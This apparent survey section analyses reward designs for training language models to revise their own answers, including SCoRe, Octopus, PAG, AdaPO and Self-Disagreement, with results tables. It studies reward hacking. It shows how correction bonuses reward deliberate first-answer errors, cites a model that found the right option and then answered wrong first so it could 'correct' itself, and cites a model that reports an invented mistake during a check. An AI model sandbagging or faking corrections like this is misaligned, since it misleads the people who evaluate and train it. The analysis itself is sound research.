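With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is +α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and zero otherwise. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1.

They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths problems and Gemini 1.0 Pro on short Python problems, then tested the second model on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. The table gives percentages, with R, H and the break-even accuracy worked out from the published shares:

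| Test | Training | First answer | Second answer | Corrected | Spoiled | R | H | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 10 | 30 | 24 |
| MATH | SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 15 | 2 | 86 |
| HumanEval | None | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 17 | 9 | 65 |
| HumanEval | SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 32 | 6 | 85 |

On MATH, second-answer accuracy rose by 23 points, mostly because the model changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. That accounts for 14.4 points, while better first answers account for 7.4 and extra corrections for only 1.2. On HumanEval, extra corrections added 7.3 points and fewer harmful changes added 1.9, while first answers got slightly worse. Gemini 1.0 Pro rarely changed correct programs to wrong ones before training, so there were fewer such errors to prevent.

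Some of the corrections are clearly real. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first calculated the product, 192, and gave the remainder as 1. On the second try, it replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. This gave an easier product, 24, and the model correctly answered 3.

Both stages seem to help. Without the bonus, the net gain on MATH fell from 4.4 to 2.6 points, and without the first stage it fell to 2.2. These differences are small, though, with the bonus accounting for nine problems out of 500.

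### How a bonus invites deliberate errors

The bonus changes less about the second answer than it seems to. Once the model has written its first answer, that answer's reward is fixed. Compared with repeating it, a correction earns 1 + α more and a spoiled answer earns 1 + α less. Averaged over many questions,

expected reward gain from revising = (1 + α) × net gain.

The break-even accuracy is therefore the same as before. If revising lowers accuracy, the bonus makes it lower the reward further. The bonus can, however, give the second answer more weight relative to the KL penalty and the first answer's own reward. The model still needs some revisions that increase its reward, which SCoRe's first stage is meant to supply.

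The bonus has a larger effect on the first answer, provided that training credits that answer with the rewards that follow it. These are the total rewards for both turns under a plain sum and two sizes of bonus. The last column is a reward that Ding and colleagues took from SRPO, the reflection-training method described earlier:

| First answer → second answer | Plain sum | Bonus, α = 0.5 | Bonus, α = 10 | SRPO reward |
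|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1.5 | 11 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −9 | −0.25 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model can already solve a problem. With a plain sum, it does best by giving the right answer twice. With α at 10, it gets a reward of 2 for giving the right answer twice and 11 for deliberately giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. The deliberate error gets a higher reward whenever 1 + α is greater than 2, which means whenever α is above 1. Kumar and colleagues recommend values in this range.

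A discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, can remove this incentive by multiplying later rewards before training credits them to an earlier turn. A right first answer that the model keeps then earns 1 + γ, and a deliberate error earns γ(1 + α), so the error earns more only if αγ is greater than 1. With α at 10, γ would have to be 0.1 or less to prevent this. Cho and colleagues also use a discount factor in their reinforcement learning for small code models, whose first answers got slightly better.

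The accuracy of SCoRe's first answers didn't collapse on MATH, so an incentive to answer badly at first and then improve doesn't always produce that behavior. The KL penalty discourages it, and training can't reinforce it until the model happens to do it.

Deliberate errors did appear in Ding and colleagues' run with the SRPO reward, which is a third higher for a deliberate error followed by a correction than for giving the right answer twice. One problem gave the ratio of two lengths as 2 to 5 and the longer length as 25. The model worked out that the shorter length was 10, checked it and wrote that the correct option was B. It then gave D as its first answer, solved the problem again and gave B. This scored as a successful correction. The model's second answers eventually got worse too.

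### Keeping the reward away from the first answer

Ding and colleagues' method, Octopus, uses the same SRPO reward without this collapse. The main difference is that they mask the first solution in the first stage, so the reward changes only the probability of the second. A KL penalty keeps the first solution close to the original model's. A deliberate error can still lead to a high reward, but training no longer makes the error more likely.

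The second stage of training unmasks the first solution only when both solutions are right or both are wrong. This lets the model learn from a correction without learning to repeat the original mistake, and it avoids penalising a correct first solution when the second is wrong.

Octopus also uses the joined examples described earlier to supply the corrections that ordinary training lacks. The model writes eight rollouts per question, each with two solutions. Joining every first solution to every second solution gives 64 combinations. If four first solutions are wrong and four second solutions are right, 16 combinations go from wrong to right, even if no original rollout contained a correction. Training uses the eight original rollouts and eight joined ones, chosen so that about half of these 16 training examples end in a right answer.

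These are the average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| SRPO, 16 rollouts | 68.3 |
| GSPO, 8 rollouts | 66.6 |
| GSPO, 16 rollouts | 70.7 |
| Octopus, 8 rollouts extended to 16 | 71.7 |
| Octopus without its first stage | 69.8 |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates using the probability of a whole response instead of each token. Octopus scores a point higher than the best version of GSPO and takes 28% less time per training step. With the same number of generated rollouts, Octopus leads GSPO by 5.1 points. Octopus's responses on MathVista are about as long as GSPO's, a little over 1,000 tokens, so its advantage doesn't come from writing more.

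It is hard to tell how much of that advantage comes from correction, because the benchmark averages count only the final answer. Ding and colleagues' plots do show that the second solutions come to outperform the first during training, and the second solutions are more accurate on MMStar, a general benchmark. On two of the seven benchmarks, Octopus and GSPO score within 0.1 points of each other.

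The joined examples may also teach a model to solve the problem again from scratch instead of finding its mistake. The right solution in a joined pair was written after a different first solution, so it can't respond to the error that now precedes it.

One of their examples fits this. Asked in how many years a chart's value was above 4%, the model read 2010 as 4.1% but didn't count it. It then wrote "Wait, let me recount" and got the same wrong total. In its second solution, it went through every year again, counted 2010 and reached the right answer. Solving the problem again fixed an error that the recount had missed, which may be good enough for a user.

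Tang, Zhang and colleagues separated the attempts differently when they trained their chart-coding model, sampling several second turns from one shared first turn. This helps because GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group.

In a hypothetical group of 16 rollouts with separate first answers, eight start right and stay right, and eight start wrong, of which one gets corrected. Nine of the 16 end up right, so the correction has an advantage of 0.88, the same as each answer that was right from the start. If all 16 rollouts instead continue from the same wrong answer and one corrects it, that correction has an advantage of 3.87, and each of the other 15 rollouts has a negative advantage.

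If the shared first answer is right, the comparison favours rollouts that keep it. The model learns separately when to keep an answer and when to change it. A deliberate error in the first turn brings no reward, because every rollout in the group shares that turn. With this method, the fully trained version described earlier learned to improve its working charts.

### Revising only when the model finds a fault

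In PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier), Jiang and colleagues have the model judge its first answer and write another only if it judges the first wrong. During training, each correct answer and each correct judgement receives a reward of 1.

Say the model flags a share t of its wrong answers and a share a of its right ones. It then fixes a share x of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a share y of the flagged right ones. The usual rates become

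R = t × x and H = a × y.

A model can now reduce its harm rate just by raising fewer false alarms, even if its revisions get no better.

The reward for judgements also encourages the model to flag mistakes that it can't fix. A model with 62% of its first answers right would earn an average of 0.62 by approving every answer, and more if it could recognise some of its errors. This incentive weakens as the model improves, because at 95% accuracy, approving every answer already earns 0.95.

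A model can also judge an answer correctly without knowing when to revise it. The judgement reward favours flagging any answer that is less than 50% likely to be right. In the earlier four-choice example, the first answer was probably wrong, though more likely to be right than any alternative, so the model should flag it but keep it.

If rewards are added across turns, a model earns as much by wrongly rejecting a right answer and writing it again as by approving it. Approval earns 1 for the answer and 1 for the judgement, while rejection earns 1 for each of the two answers and nothing for the judgement. Jiang and colleagues also use a progress bonus, so a deliberate error could earn even more. They avoid both problems by crediting each turn only with its own reward (a discount factor of zero), and report that this was crucial for stable training.

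After training with PAG, revision raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH from 62.2% to 65.2%, and Llama 3 8B's from 35.1% to 36.7%. With ordinary two-turn training, accuracy after revision was 64.0% for Qwen and 35.4% for Llama. Nearly all of Qwen's 1.2-point advantage with PAG came from a larger gain in revision, while all of Llama's came from better first answers, since revision added 1.6 points with PAG and 2.1 with ordinary training.

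PAG also skips the separate first stage that SCoRe needs. Jiang and colleagues argue that PAG prevents collapse because the share of second answers that differ from the first stays higher. This share is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because PAG writes a second answer only after rejecting the first. If the share is calculated only from those cases, it leaves out most of the answers that the model would have repeated.

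### Rewards that follow the error rate

The fixed rewards that Wang and colleagues tried on a VLM led either to deliberate errors or to almost no gain from revision. Their solution, AdaPO, sets the rewards separately for each question. It measures the error rate P among the first answers in a group of rollouts, then changes the rewards around a threshold of 0.6:

- correcting a wrong answer earns 1 + (P − 0.6)
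- keeping a right answer earns 1 − (P − 0.6)
- spoiling a right answer earns −1 + 0.5P
- staying wrong earns −1 − 0.5P

(The paper's table of settings prints the signs in the first two lines the other way round, but its text and worked example agree with this version.)

| Error rate on the question | Correct a wrong answer | Keep a right answer | Spoil a right answer | Stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
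| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.05 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.55 | −1.45 |

Unlike SCoRe's bonus, this moves the break-even point. On a question with a 90% error rate, correcting a wrong answer scores 2.75 more than staying wrong, while spoiling a right answer scores only 1.25 less than keeping it. At a 10% error rate, the gain from correcting is 1.55 and the loss from spoiling is 2.45. With the rough rates estimated earlier for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, revising would be worth more than repeating on questions the model gets right less than about 37% of the time, up from 29%.

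The model still has an incentive to make deliberate errors. On the hardest questions, a model that knows the answer earns 1.3 by getting it wrong first and then correcting it, but only 0.7 by getting it right twice. Deliberate errors would also raise the measured error rate, which would raise the reward for correcting them. On easy questions, the same feedback favours honest first answers.

As a safeguard, AdaPO uses a KL penalty that grows with the gap between the rewards for correcting an answer and for keeping it. When the reward for correcting is larger, the penalty on changing the first answer increases, up to seven times its usual strength at a 90% error rate. When the reward for keeping is larger, the penalty on changing the second answer increases instead. Wang and colleagues intend this second increase to stop the model from learning simple repetition.

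These are the average accuracies on eight image benchmarks:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | First answer | Second answer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.2 | −5.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 57.0 | 55.8 | −1.2 |
| SCoRe | 51.8 | 54.3 | +2.5 |
| AdaPO | 57.6 | 60.2 | +2.6 |
| AdaPO without the changing KL penalty | 56.2 | 58.6 | +2.4 |
| AdaPO without data filtering | 54.3 | 57.5 | +3.2 |

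AdaPO's second answers were more accurate than its first on all eight benchmarks. A net gain of 2.6 points means it corrected at least 6% of its wrong answers, so it learned to do more than leave right answers alone. Removing the changing KL penalty lowered first-answer accuracy by 1.4 points but hardly affected the gain from revising, roughly as expected if the penalty mainly protects the first answer. Net gain can also grow because first answers get worse, and the version without data filtering had the largest net gain but lower final accuracy.

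The published examples include a second look that only appears to check the answer. The model first calculates that a container is 2.88 centimetres high, which is 0.0288 metres, and picks 0.08 metres as the closest option. When asked to evaluate this answer, it reports "a small mistake" in converting the units, then repeats the same conversion and picks the same option. Both answers match the answer key, so a reward based only on the final choice can't discourage the model from inventing a mistake.

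### Arguing against its own answer

Another approach gives the model a specific objection to accept or reject. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained text-only models to answer a question, write the strongest case against their answer, decide whether that case is right and then answer again. They call this Self-Disagreement. The model writes the objection without seeing the correct answer, so the procedure still uses no external feedback when the model runs alone. Training never rewards the objection itself.

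The first and final answers each earn 1 if they are right, and a correct ruling on the objection earns 0.4. The model loses 0.5 if it gives up a right answer, or if it rejects a right objection and ends up wrong. The final answer's reward doubles if the first answer and the objection were both wrong.

Abbasloo and Cheng had already seen deliberately wrong first answers in their own training code, so they checked for them. The reward gives a model little reason to produce them. A model that is right throughout receives 2.4. One that starts wrong can at best match that, and only by finding an answer that appeared in neither its first attempt nor its objection. First-answer accuracy didn't fall during training and ended about as high as it did with training on single answers. This rules out a large-scale collapse, but not occasional deliberate errors.

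They measured accuracy before and after the model's own objection on nine benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-8B: first | Qwen3-8B: final | Gemma 2 9B: first | Gemma 2 9B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 19.9 |
| Single answers only | 54.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 | 23.1 |
| SCoRe | 55.3 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 31.5 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 | 36.9 | 37.8 |

Self-Disagreement removed the damage but added only 0.3 and 0.9 points to the first answers. SCoRe's losses here are consistent with its earlier gains, because its training included a plain request to reconsider and no opposing argument.

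The models also became harder to persuade in general. A separate test challenged Qwen3-8B's answers with objections from 17 sources, most of them other models. After training, the model kept 89% of its right answers when the objection was wrong, up from 53%, but it switched to the right answer only 53% of the time when the objection was right, down from 84%.

When every model faced the same first answers and objections, the average of the two rates was still 5 points higher for trained Qwen and 17 points higher for trained Gemma, so training did more than make them stubborn. But one part of the reward mainly increased stubbornness. Compared with requiring a ruling without rewarding it, rewarding it made Qwen keep about 6 points more of its right answers and accept about 8 points fewer of the right objections, with no clear change in the average. This may matter for PAG, which also rewards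 correct judgements.

The content of the objection mattered. Training against a fixed, vague complaint improved on the untrained Qwen by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the full method. Training against objections from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved on it by 5.1 points, so a stronger critic's objections were no better than the model's own.

### Learning from preferences

Two methods for VLMs learn from pairs of responses instead of sampling rollouts for a reward. He and colleagues use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which compares a preferred response with a worse one and minimises

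−log σ(β × [log(π⁺ ÷ ref⁺) − log(π⁻ ÷ ref⁻)]).

Here π⁺ and π⁻ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and the worse response, ref⁺ and ref⁻ are the reference model's, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the worse one. A correction contributes to training once it is in the data, however rarely the model would revise.

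He and colleagues have the VLM answer and revise, then train it to prefer the right responses over the wrong ones. A harmful revision is as useful for training as a successful one, because each gives a right and a wrong response to the same question. The training aims to get the answer right the first time and doesn't make the second answer worth more than the first.

In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang train the revision itself. They build pairs of better and worse reasoning, partly by distorting the image so that the model reasons badly about it, and adjust β to the difference in quality within each pair. The model first learns from 20,000 annotated examples, then trains on data it generates itself. Its average score on eight benchmarks rises from 64.1 for the first answer to 65.4 after correction. The three comparable models they tested all did slightly or much worse after revising.

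### If a judge gives the reward

SCoRe, Octopus, PAG, AdaPO and Self-Disagreement all use checked rewards. (AdaPO's "Adaptive Reward Model" is the set of formulas above, not a trained judge.) Combining SCoRe's bonus with a learned reward would multiply the judge's biases along with everything else. The earlier formula for a judge that makes mistakes, with d as its bias towards revised text, becomes

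expected reward gain from revising = (1 + α) × [(s − f) × net gain + d].

Llama-3.1-70B lost 1.1 points on BoolQ by revising. If the faulty judge from earlier, with s − f at 0.50, scored its answers and favoured revised text by just one percentage point, revising would earn 0.0045 more reward than repeating. With the bonus at α = 10, it would earn 0.05 more. The bonus doesn't change which choice earns more reward, but it makes the effect of a small bias much larger relative to a KL or length penalty. Training would then push the model more strongly towards revisions that the judge scores higher but that lower the model's accuracy.

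### Compared with answering once

A developer could also skip revision and train the model to give one good answer. That is a harder comparison than the untrained model, and four of the studies allow it. The table starts from the first-answer accuracy of a model trained on single answers and adds the difference in first answers and the net gain from revising:

| Method | Model | Single-answer training | Difference in first answers | Net gain | Final difference |
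|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.8 | −1.8 | +4.4 | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.6 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| SCoRe | Llama 3 8B | 32.4 | −0.4 | +3.2 | +2.8 |
| SCoRe | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.0 | −5.2 | +2.5 | −2.7 |
| PAG | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.6 | +0.6 | +3.0 | +3.6 |
| PAG | Llama 3 8B | 32.4 | +2.7 | +1.6 | +4.3 |
| AdaPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.0 | +0.6 | +2.6 | +3.2 |
| Self-Disagreement | Qwen3-8B | 54.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
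| Self-Disagreement | Gemma 2 9B | 37.0 | −0.1 | +0.9 | +0.8 |

Revision raises accuracy in every row, but SCoRe often lowers first-answer accuracy in the process. In the most extreme case, the VLM's second answers after SCoRe training were less accurate than the untrained model's first answers, and its first-answer accuracy on MMMU fell from 54.3% to 39.4%. Wang and colleagues set α to 10, so this could reflect the incentive to start with a wrong answer. Alternatively, the run may have been badly tuned, since they trained SCoRe with a learning rate 40 times AdaPO's. Jiang and colleagues reimplemented SCoRe on the two small text models, where it scored 0.1 to 0.2 points below ordinary two-turn training.

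Revising also takes more computation, which a developer could use for majority voting instead. Kumar and colleagues found that, with 32 solutions per maths problem, a model trained to revise gained more from revising than from extra fresh attempts. Voting among 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each one and then voting raised it by 10.5.
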